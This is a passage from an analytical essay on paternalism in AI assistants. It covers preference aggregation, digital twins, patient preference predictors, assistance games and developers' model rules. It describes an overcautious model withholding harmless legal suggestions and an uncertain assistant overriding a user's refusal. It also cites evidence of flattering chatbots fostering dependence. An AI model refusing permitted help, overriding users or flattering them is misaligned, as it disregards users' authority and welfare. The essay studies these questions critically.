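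Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, study rules under which nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. One rule holds a separate vote on each decision and records only which option each person prefers. Another picks a person at random and follows that person's preferences. Under both rules, the strength of people's preferences makes no difference, so they can't benefit from exaggerating, but those with a great deal at stake also get no extra weight.

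Whitfill and Slocum ask people directly how strong their preferences are. They proved that choices between answers can't always identify the best language model, even for a single person, because a model may improve one answer and make another worse, and choices don't show which change matters more. So they asked five raters how much they would pay to replace one answer with a better one, and collected judgements on more than 25,000 pairs. The raters said this took 6% to 10% longer than just choosing. A model trained on these amounts predicted further amounts with 56% less squared error than one trained on choices alone. This is encouraging but not surprising, since only the first model had learned from amounts. The researchers also report better results on Arena-Hard, a test of chatbots' answers.

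The raters never had to pay the amounts they stated, and the method assumes that an extra dollar is worth the same to a person however much money she has. To make raters comparable, Whitfill and Slocum divide each rater's amounts by that rater's standard deviation. Suppose Ana would pay $1, $2 and $3 for three improvements, and Ben would pay $10, $20 and $30. After the division, their answers are identical, which is right if Ben offers more only because he is richer, but wrong if he cares ten times as much. In the guitar example, if the forty offer five times as much as the others for every improvement, the division removes their advantage and A wins by 60 to 40.

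Whitfill and Slocum avoid part of this difficulty by interpreting all the amounts as estimates of the developer's preference. On this interpretation, dividing by the standard deviation corrects for raters who report the same thing on different scales, and nobody is adding up welfare. A developer who claims that the resulting chatbot is best for the raters, or for the public, is again making a comparison between people.

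Wojtowicz and colleagues suggest making the comparison openly, by estimating each person's utilities separately and adding them up with weights that somebody has to choose. They cite a theorem of Harsanyi's in support of weighted sums, and show how to maximize the total while limiting how much any person or group can lose. Their model assumes that everyone follows the Bradley-Terry rule with β equal to 1, so it would assign the forty a gap of 5 whether they care more or are just more consistent.

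With equal weights, B wins by 200 to 60. Developers who believe the forty are only more consistent could give each of them a weight of one fifth, and A would win by 60 to 40. Any weight below 0.3 gives the same winner. Robbins asked economists to state such assumptions openly. If developers published the weight, people who disagree with it could work out how far it must change to reverse the decision.

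## AI systems that decide what is good for their users

A chatbot is trained on many people's choices but talks to one person at a time. When Ana asks an AI assistant to open the video app at nine o'clock, it may have her viewing record, her remark that she wants to practise the guitar, and an estimate of whether watching or practising would do her more good. Its developers have to decide how far it should act on that estimate.

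### From complying to refusing

An assistant can respond to Ana in at least six ways. Some are paternalistic because they limit or steer her choices for her own good, and each conflicts with a different part of Mises and Rothbard's argument.

| Response | Example | Is it paternalistic? | Claim that bears on it most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | Opens the app | No | Only actions are evidence of what she prefers |
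| Inform | Tells her she watched for 40 hours last month | Only if it picks facts to steer her | Nobody else can find out what would satisfy her |
| Ask | "Videos, or the guitar?" | Not if it accepts her answer | Only actions are evidence of what she prefers |
| Advise against | Says she may regret the videos | Mildly, but she can ignore it | Nobody else can find out what would satisfy her |
| Change the default | Opens a guitar lesson unless she objects | Yes, unless she asked for it | Nobody else can find out what would satisfy her |
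| Refuse | Won't open the app tonight | Yes, if it refuses for her sake | Her own valuations are the standard |

Whether an assistant is being paternalistic depends on its reasons as much as on what it does. An assistant that refuses to play videos at full volume at midnight because the neighbours are asleep isn't being paternalistic. Advice can also go wrong in more than one way. Telling a user who spends her evenings watching videos "You told me you regret these evenings" appeals to her own standard and could at worst be mistaken, whereas telling her "Music is a better use of a life" replaces her standard with someone else's.

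Rothbard's remaining claim, that satisfaction has no unit, matters little when the assistant deals only with Ana, but it matters when a developer sets one default for everyone. That default may help Ana and annoy Ben, so someone has to decide whether her gain is worth his loss.

### How well models predict individuals

To test how much a language model can learn about a person, researchers have had it answer questions in that person's place. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interview 1,052 American adults about their lives and opinions for about two hours each. The participants also filled in surveys and played economic games for real money. In the current version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 reads one person's material and predicts their answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey,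 a long-running survey of American attitudes. The researchers withheld the answers to those questions and removed questions that overlapped too closely with the interview.

| Source of the prediction | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| The person's demographic details | 60.4% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
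| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

A model given someone's age, sex, race and politics did hardly better than one that gave everybody the same answers. Giving a model the interview clearly improved the results. A smaller model that the researchers also trained on other participants' answers to the same questions did better still, at 75.2%.

The bottom row is a useful benchmark, but a model can score higher. Suppose a question has two possible answers and people give their usual one 88% of the time. Their answers on two occasions will then match 0.88² + 0.12² ≈ 79% of the time. A model that always predicted each person's usual answer would be right 88% of the time, so it would be more accurate than a prediction based on the person's earlier answer.

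The two-hour interviews gave the model a good deal of information about what people think, but they didn't help it predict choices in games, such as how much money to share with a stranger. The model's average error was 0.29 with the interview and surveys and 0.27 with demographic details alone. Participants' own earlier choices predicted their later ones with an average error of 0.21. The simulated people also behaved too much like textbook economic agents who maximise their earnings.

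Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, reached a much less favourable result. A "digital twin" is a language model given one person's data and asked to answer as that person would. The researchers built each twin from one person's answers to more than 500 questions, on topics including personality, reasoning and attitudes to money. They then invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a particular article or apply for a particular job.

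They scored each of the twin's answers by its distance from the person's real answer. If the person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin is off by one step out of a possible six and scores 0.833.

| Source of the prediction | Average accuracy | Average correlation with the real answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| The model with no personal data | 0.734 | 0.08 |
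| Demographic details | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Full data on the person | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The 500 answers produced no statistically significant improvement in the model's accuracy over what it achieved with 14 demographic facts. They modestly improved the correlation, which measures whether the twins of people who gave high answers also gave high answers. If answers follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.20 means the twins put two randomly chosen people in the right order about 56% of the time.

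The same twins had looked better in an earlier test. They scored 0.72, 88% of the score people got when they answered the same questions again, according to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026). But Peng and colleagues point out that the test didn't compare the twins with simpler predictions and relied on well-known experiments whose results may have been in the model's training data.

The two research groups used different models and scoring methods, so their numbers aren't directly comparable. A plausible reason for the contrast is that someone who spends two hours describing her family, faith and politics reveals a lot about how she will answer questions on those subjects, but less about how she will react to a situation she hasn't met before. An assistant guessing whether Ana would enjoy a beginners' guitar course has the harder task of predicting her reaction to something new.

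It does have an advantage over both groups, because it can watch Ana for months. *Synthetic Personalities* notes that published research has yet to build twins from the records companies already keep, such as loyalty programmes and repeated customer surveys. Such records might improve predictions of what Ana will do next but, like her video record, they don't show which choices she would rather not have made.

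### Predicting what patients want

Doctors have a better reason than most to want such predictions, since an unconscious patient can't answer questions and relatives guess the patient's wishes correctly only about two thirds of the time. In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a "patient preference predictor". As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes it, researchers would survey many people about their circumstances, values and experience of illness, and which treatments they would want in imaginary cases. A statistical model would then estimate how likely a patient with given characteristics would be to want, say, a ventilator.

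This would refine the crude rule of guessing the most common answer, but it would still treat a patient as one of a type. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* proposes a model of the individual instead. It opens with S, a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state after a cardiac arrest. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about whether she would want to be kept alive. A model trained on S's own writing could at least provide evidence that came from neither side of the family.

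Researchers would have to test such a model on people who can still answer. Peng and colleagues' results suggest they should also compare its predictions with ones based only on demographic details before concluding that it captures anything specific to the individual.

The choice also has to depend on the patient's values, because if one treatment were clearly best, doctors could simply give it. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* argues that it often does, since there may be no medically superior option and patients weigh the same risks and benefits differently.

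People can support using a system to predict what a patient would choose without wanting it to make the decision. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had made medical decisions for relatives. Of these, 21 supported using a predictor, though a common view among them was that relatives should decide how to use the prediction. The other five said they wouldn't use one because they had based their decisions on the patient's best interests, not on what the patient would have chosen. Some interviewees feared that hospitals would use the prediction to deny expensive care.

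So even a predictor that was always right would not have settled who should decide. The relatives wanted to be better informed and to remain in charge. Their position is weaker than Ana's would be, because they were claiming authority over someone else's life. A patient might reasonably object if his daughter knew what he would want and did something different. Nobody has a comparable objection to Ana deciding how to spend her own evening.

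More data can therefore weaken the argument that outsiders don't know enough, and to some extent it already has, but it doesn't change Ana's right to decide how she spends her evening. If an assistant knew for certain that she would regret watching the videos, it would have a very good reason to tell her, but whether to open the app would still be her decision.

### The case for acting on welfare

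Sunstein argued in 2024 that AI could power "choice engines", which would help people who lack information or have behavioural biases. A choice engine for car buyers might ask what a buyer cares about, add up fuel costs over the life of each car, and recommend three. It could also take account of costs that people impose on their future selves, which economists call internalities. Choice engines are appealing because they can make a separate recommendation to each person, so Rizzo and Whitman's objection that one tax or ban can't suit everybody has less force against them.

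Sunstein responds to the charge of paternalism by calling for a high degree of freedom of choice, since people care about different things. He also warns that self-interested sellers could use the same tools to exploit buyers, and that AI systems may have biases of their own, including some that nobody has named yet.

*Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar and colleagues, 2025) shows that a system can help a user by narrowing the options even if it ranks them differently from the user. For example, Alice prefers route 1 to route 2 and route 2 to route 3, but one time in ten she mistakes route 2 for the best. If an app that shares her ranking shows her routes 1 and 2, she will still choose wrongly one time in ten. If an app with a different ranking shows her routes 1 and 3, she will always choose correctly, because she never confuses those two.

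The result holds only if the favourite is on the list. If the app showed only routes 2 and 3, Alice could never take route 1, and she might not know it existed. Narrowing the options is harmless when users ask for a short list and can open the full one, but otherwise it effectively prevents them from choosing the missing options without their knowing it.

*We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct proposal. It argues that current training rewards whatever a user or rater likes at the end of one reply. A woman who keeps asking a chatbot about ambiguous messages from a man she likes will get the comforting answer that he is probably just busy. Each reply may be reasonable, but over several weeks the replies may help her put off admitting that he isn't interested. Raters who see one reply at a time will not penalise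 this effect.

Anderson and colleagues want developers to offer at least one mode that they train and test for long-term outcomes, such as less regret and more progress towards the user's goals. They describe three kinds of training signal, from cheapest to most expensive:

- Raters can score single replies for features that psychologists associate with well-being, such as helping someone tolerate uncertainty.
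- A second model can learn to predict from part of a conversation how things will turn out.
- Developers can follow users up days or weeks later and train the system to prefer conversations that ended well.

They answer the charge of paternalism by saying that users would choose both the mode and a role within it. A "concierge" does what Ana asks, a "collaborator" thinks the matter through with her, and a "coach" challenges her. When the coach objects, it gives a short reason based on her stated goals, and she can override it or switch it off. They concede that this doesn't remove paternalism entirely, because the labels and default settings can steer people.

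This is a good answer for Ana, who wants help with her evenings. It does less for people who don't think they have a problem, and a flattering chatbot may harm those people most. The outcome measures also need care, because a system can reduce regret by helping people choose better or by persuading them that whatever they chose was fine.

In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), some of whom work at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, argue that AI developers should aim at human flourishing. A system that avoids every harm on a list may still do people little good. They compare AI safety research to psychology before it began studying happiness as well as mental illness. They include health, meaning, character and close relationships in flourishing, but want users and communities to decide what it consists of.

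One proposal distinguishes "consented guidance", where Ana authorises a system to bring her actions into line with her longer-term goals, from "technocratic imposition", where someone else defines or enforces those goals. Users who want a system that simply follows instructions should be able to have one. The proposal respects Ana's authority, and it permits a good deal of interference if she has agreed to it. But a list of what is good for people that includes character and virtue is already an objective list theory of welfare, and somebody has to write the default version that people get before they choose anything.

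An assistant can sometimes serve a user's longer-term goal without refusing anything. Zhao and colleagues built a system that, when an overcommitted student has a chatbot do her homework, offers to reserve time in her calendar for learning. If the system is wrong about what she needs, she can use that time for something else.

### Whose values, whose mistakes, whose profits

A developer who wants to correct people's preferences has to say which ones are faulty. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) accepts that the preferences alone can't settle this, but doesn't conclude that developers should stop making such judgements. It proposes that AI systems represent values together with the reasons for them, so that other people can examine and dispute them.

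Values other than the user's well-being can easily enter these systems. Anderson and colleagues, for example, propose adding constraints to prevent harm to other people and to protect "shared epistemic ground", meaning a common basis of facts. These constraints may be good ones for a chatbot to have, but a user who turns on a well-being mode probably expects it to serve her own well-being, and she ought to know if it is also designed to protect other people.

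A wrong judgement is more serious when an assistant has many users. Suppose an assistant suggests the guitar to ten million people with Ana's record, and they all follow the suggestion. On the earlier figures, someone who watches from habit gains 0.61 by switching, and someone who really prefers the videos loses 1.39. If 70% watch from habit, the average person gains 0.7 × 0.61 − 0.3 × 1.39 ≈ 0.01, but three million people are worse off. If the true share is 60%, the average person loses 0.19, and the assistant repeats the mistake ten million times an evening. Averaging these figures also assumes that a point is worth the same to everyone.

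Friends also give plenty of bad advice, but ten million of them wouldn't all make the same mistake, and people could notice whose friends had been right. The main worry in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (Koralus, 2025) is similar. Koralus argues that societies learn because many people try different things, and that a few AI systems would inhibit this by steering everybody towards the same choices. He doesn't think people can do without AI help, because life is getting too complicated and people who refuse the help may become ineffective. He therefore wants assistants that ask people questions, as Socrates did, and leave the judgement to them.

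Defenders of nudging reply that steering is unavoidable because every choice has to be presented in some way. Sunstein has called it pointless to wish choice architecture away. Koralus answers that many old cities took shape without a planner, and that calling their layout "planning" hides how they differ from planned cities. An assistant answering Ana has to mention one option first, but it could list the options at random or in the order she mentioned them, without working out which order would get her to the guitar.

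According to a 2022 analysis he cites, no evidence for nudging remains after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results. If so, familiar nudges are both less useful than their supporters believe and less dangerous than he fears. His argument then depends on AI systems being much more persuasive than the layout of a cafeteria counter, which may well be true of a system that has learned about Ana and talks to her every day.

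The evidence on dependence is more direct. Anderson and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which people readily followed personal advice from AI but were no better off, and a 2026 study in *Science* in which flattering models made people more dependent and less inclined to act for others' benefit. These findings are evidence against careless advice and flattery at least as much as against paternalism, and they suggest that a system that always agrees with its users isn't a neutral alternative to one that tries to improve them.

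Developers also have their own interests. Edelman and colleagues trace how a person's wish for connection becomes an engagement score for the recommender system, then a count of daily users for the company, then quarterly revenue for investors. Much of what the person wanted is left out of these measures. If Ana would be better off putting her phone down, a company that charges by use loses money when its assistant tells her so. Anderson and colleagues propose that companies disclose what each mode aims to do and rerun the same tests after every major update. That would help if outsiders could run the tests too, since a company has a commercial interest in saying that its product promotes flourishing.

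### When an uncertain assistant has reason to ask

Assistance games offer a way to build a system that helps people without assuming it knows what they want. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues introduced the idea in 2016. A person and a machine act together and are scored by the same reward function, but only the person knows what it is. The machine assigns probabilities to several candidate reward functions and revises them as it watches the person or asks her questions. Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues later showed that such a machine has a reason to let the person switch it off, because it can learn something about the reward from her decision to do so.

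The guitar example shows why the assistant has a reason to ask and what can remove that reason. The assistant can suggest the guitar at once, or ask Ana first and do as she says. We give an evening of videos a value of 0 and assume she follows any suggestion.

| Probability that she watches from habit | Average gain if it suggests the guitar | Average gain if it asks and she answers correctly | Share of wrong answers at which asking stops paying |
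|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.01 | 0.43 | 49% |
| 80% | 0.21 | 0.49 | 36% |
| 99% | 0.59 | 0.60 | 2% |

If there is an 80% chance that she prefers the guitar, suggesting it gains an average of 0.8 × 0.61 − 0.2 × 1.39 ≈ 0.21. Asking her avoids the loss when she prefers the videos, so it gains 0.8 × 0.61 ≈ 0.49. The assistant therefore does better by asking, even without a rule requiring it to respect her wishes.

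The assistant has almost no reason to ask her when it is nearly certain. If it is 99% sure, asking adds only about 0.01, and even a slight nuisance would outweigh that. It also has no reason to ask if it thinks she answers badly. An assistant that is 80% sure would do better to ignore her if she gave the wrong answer more than 36% of the time. One that is 99% sure would ignore her if it thought she was wrong even 3% of the time, and people tempted by an app at nine o'clock are probably wrong more often than that.

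This is a problem because the assistant is not always right to be so certain. It can only choose among the candidates its designers gave it. Suppose Ana opens the app to watch guitar lessons, and neither candidate allows for this. The assistant may still become more and more confident in whichever one fits her record better, and treat her protests as more evidence of habit.

In an assistance game, Ana's reward function defines success, but the assistant treats her "no" only as evidence about that function, so other evidence can outweigh her refusal. Developers who want her refusal to be final have to add that as a separate rule. They will then sometimes have to accept an outcome that the assistant expects to be worse for her.

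### Standards for a good assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should aim to meet standards appropriate to its role, rather than treat preferences as its target. In their view, the people the system affects should negotiate and agree on those standards. A system that only plans journeys can safely maximise a score, because travellers are usually willing to trade time against cost. A general assistant cannot, because it deals with many parts of a person's life, and her preferences may change or conflict across them.

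They think developers are already doing something like this without saying so. When raters judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, they are usually applying a standard for good answers rather than reporting what they personally want. Their judgements are useful because they help the system learn that standard.

The standard for a general assistant would be the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant admits when it is unsure what the user wants, and doesn't assume that what she prefers in one setting carries over to another. When her options are hard to compare, it helps her make an informed decision and doesn't pretend to know which is best. It recognises that her values may matter more than her immediate request, and lets those values develop without manipulating her. It also takes other people into account, so if a user wants to hurt somebody in anger, it may try to dissuade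 her and may refuse to help.

This removes one difficulty, because the assistant doesn't have to establish whether Ana truly prefers the videos or the guitar. It can remind her of her plan for the evening and then open the app.

The proposal also explains why the right amount of interference varies by role. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) gives the example of nurses, who may learn to focus on caring for the whole patient, and physicians, who may focus on diagnosis. Both follow the same broad principles of medical ethics, but averaging their preferences would blur the difference between their jobs. Similarly, a music teacher can reasonably tell Ana to practise, but a taxi driver who refused to take her to the theatre until she had practised would overstep his role.

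Nobody has yet settled what a general assistant's role is. Doctors' standards developed over a long time, with training, licences and courts to enforce them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that society will have to decide collectively what a good assistant does, and until it has, the developer decides. Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most leave values undefined and use preferences instead. They add that as researchers replace human raters with AI models, people may lose ways to contest the values that these systems learn.

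London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, define helping more exactly, starting from what a person is able to do and be. This depends on her resources and her capacity to use them. A two-storey house, for example, provides safe shelter to someone who can climb stairs but not to someone who no longer can. A system assists a person if it puts her in a better position to pursue the plans that matter to her. By this test, a daily reminder to practise doesn't assist Ana if she has stopped because her wrist hurts. An earlier definition says a machine assists whenever it helps someone reach a goal she has set. London and Heidari criticise it for counting trivial goals with no real connection to her well-being. Their stricter test requires the assistant to judge which goals have that connection, so it again relies on some outside judgement, though they don't intend developers to automate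 the test.

### Developers' rules and models' behaviour

Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models (January 2026 version), Claude should respect people's choices, including ones it would not make itself, and care about users' long-term well-being without being paternalistic. If someone wants help with something legal that endangers only that person, Claude should weigh their welfare against their autonomy and generally err on the side of autonomy. Relying on Claude is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for working code may not want to learn programming.

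The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec take a similar position. If a conversation seems to conflict with the user's long-term goals, the assistant should point this out briefly and respectfully. Once the user understands the concern, the assistant should respect their decision.

Both companies let the model advise against what a user wants, but tell it to defer to the user afterwards in most cases. Their rules differ mainly in how much they leave to the model's judgement. Anthropic asks the model to judge what the user would endorse on reflection, which is a version of the true-preferences standard and has the same problems. OpenAI's rule refers to a decision the user has actually made, so it is easier to check, but it gives less guidance on users who keep making a decision they regret.

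*Adaptive Capitulation* (Lee, 2026) suggests that such rules leave a lot of room for variation in deployed models. In March 2026, Lee sent three short conversations to models from three companies, before those companies' current flagships came out. In each conversation, a user says she felt as if she were dying today and that people treat her as past her prime at thirty. She then asks which luxury item would make her look impressive, how to meet somebody famous, or how to lose weight with appetite suppressants and perhaps cosmetic surgery. Lee recorded whether each reply said that what she asked for wouldn't solve the underlying problem, and whether the reply helped her pursue it as a solution anyway.

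| Model | Redirected her from the purchase, partner or treatment | Helped her pursue it as a solution |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 | 93% | 0% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94% | 91% |
| Grok 4.1 | 96% | 99% |

GPT, Grok and Claude nearly always told the user that a bag or a famous partner wouldn't fix how she felt. GPT and Grok then usually recommended bags or ways to meet celebrities anyway, a pattern Lee calls "adaptive capitulation". Claude recommended none, and in the conversation about the bag it asked an average of four questions instead. Asking questions instead of answering can amount to a polite refusal, because the decision stays with the user only if she can get what she wants by answering them.

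Lee treats helping the user as a failure because it reinforces her belief that buying something will make people respect her. Mises would have objected to this judgement about her welfare. Withholding suggestions for a legal, harmless handbag is hard to reconcile with a rule that favours autonomy, although her first message gives some reason for caution. The case for caution is stronger with appetite suppressants, which could physically harm the user. Lee proposes that the model give a supportive answer with one reminder that the user's worth doesn't depend on the purchase, and not contest her goal.

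The percentages look more precise than they are. Each model answered each of the same three scripts 100 times on one day, with settings that keep replies similar, so its 300 replies show only how it handles three situations. Nobody followed up with real users to find out whether those who got a list of handbags fared worse.

### Children, crises and rules made in advance

Nothing in Mises's five steps refers to age, so they also apply to a four-year-old who reaches for a fifth biscuit. He acts for a purpose, and by the same reasoning nobody could say that he would be happier without it. Almost everybody rejects this conclusion, including Anderson and colleagues, who use a parent refusing sweets as a model of good care. To reject it, we have to add a condition about competence, but adults also vary in competence. Most legal systems handle this with an age threshold, above which people may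 make bad decisions about their own lives even if a clever fifteen-year-old would make better ones.

An assistant can follow the same approach, but it often doesn't know how old its user is. In December 2025, OpenAI added principles for users under 18 to its Model Spec. These principles put young users' safety ahead of other interests, such as intellectual freedom. If an assistant guesses age from the conversation, it will treat some adults as children. Those adults need a way to correct the mistake, but proving their age means giving up some privacy. An assistant also has less standing than a parent to make decisions for a child, because the parent is responsible for the child and will still be there next year. It therefore has good reason to involve a parent where that is safe.

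In an acute crisis, the argument for respecting a choice may not apply. Like the man on Mill's unsafe bridge, someone who is suicidal or has lost touch with reality may later be grateful that somebody stepped in. Anderson and colleagues describe press reports of users who told a chatbot about sleepless nights and mounting distress, and it kept replying in the same enthusiastic tone. In some cases, relatives called emergency services.

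How strongly an assistant should react depends on how often it is wrong. Suppose one conversation in a thousand involves a real crisis, and the assistant recognises 90% of these but wrongly flags 1% of the others. In a million conversations, it will flag 900 real crises and 9,990 ordinary conversations, so only about 8% of the people it flags are in danger. Asking whether someone is safe, or giving the number of a helpline, does very little harm to the other 92%. Calling the police would seriously harm most of them. Anderson and colleagues suggest that the assistant should first slow the conversation down, name the pattern it sees and ask about it. This approach suits these error rates, provided the assistant moves faster when someone says they are about to act.

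People who ask in advance to be restrained present a different problem, because both the request and the later objection are their own. On Sunday, Ana tells the assistant to keep the video app closed after nine for the next four weeks. On Tuesday at nine, she tells it to open the app. Mises would favor Tuesday's choice over Sunday's plan. But setting up the block was also an action, and by Rothbard's rule it demonstrated a preference for fewer options. An assistant that opens the app whenever she asks therefore denies her the restriction she chose.

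An assistant that keeps the app closed under these conditions isn't replacing her valuations with its own. It can also let her decide how long the rule lasts, what counts as an exception, and how long she must wait before she can cancel it. A day's delay, like the one in Allcott and colleagues' experiment, would stop her from cancelling on impulse, but also from watching a friend's concert that she hears about at half past eight. A ten-minute wait would let her see the concert, but would do less to stop her from watching out of habit. She knows better than the assistant which mistake she would mind more, and she can change the wait after trying it for a few weeks.
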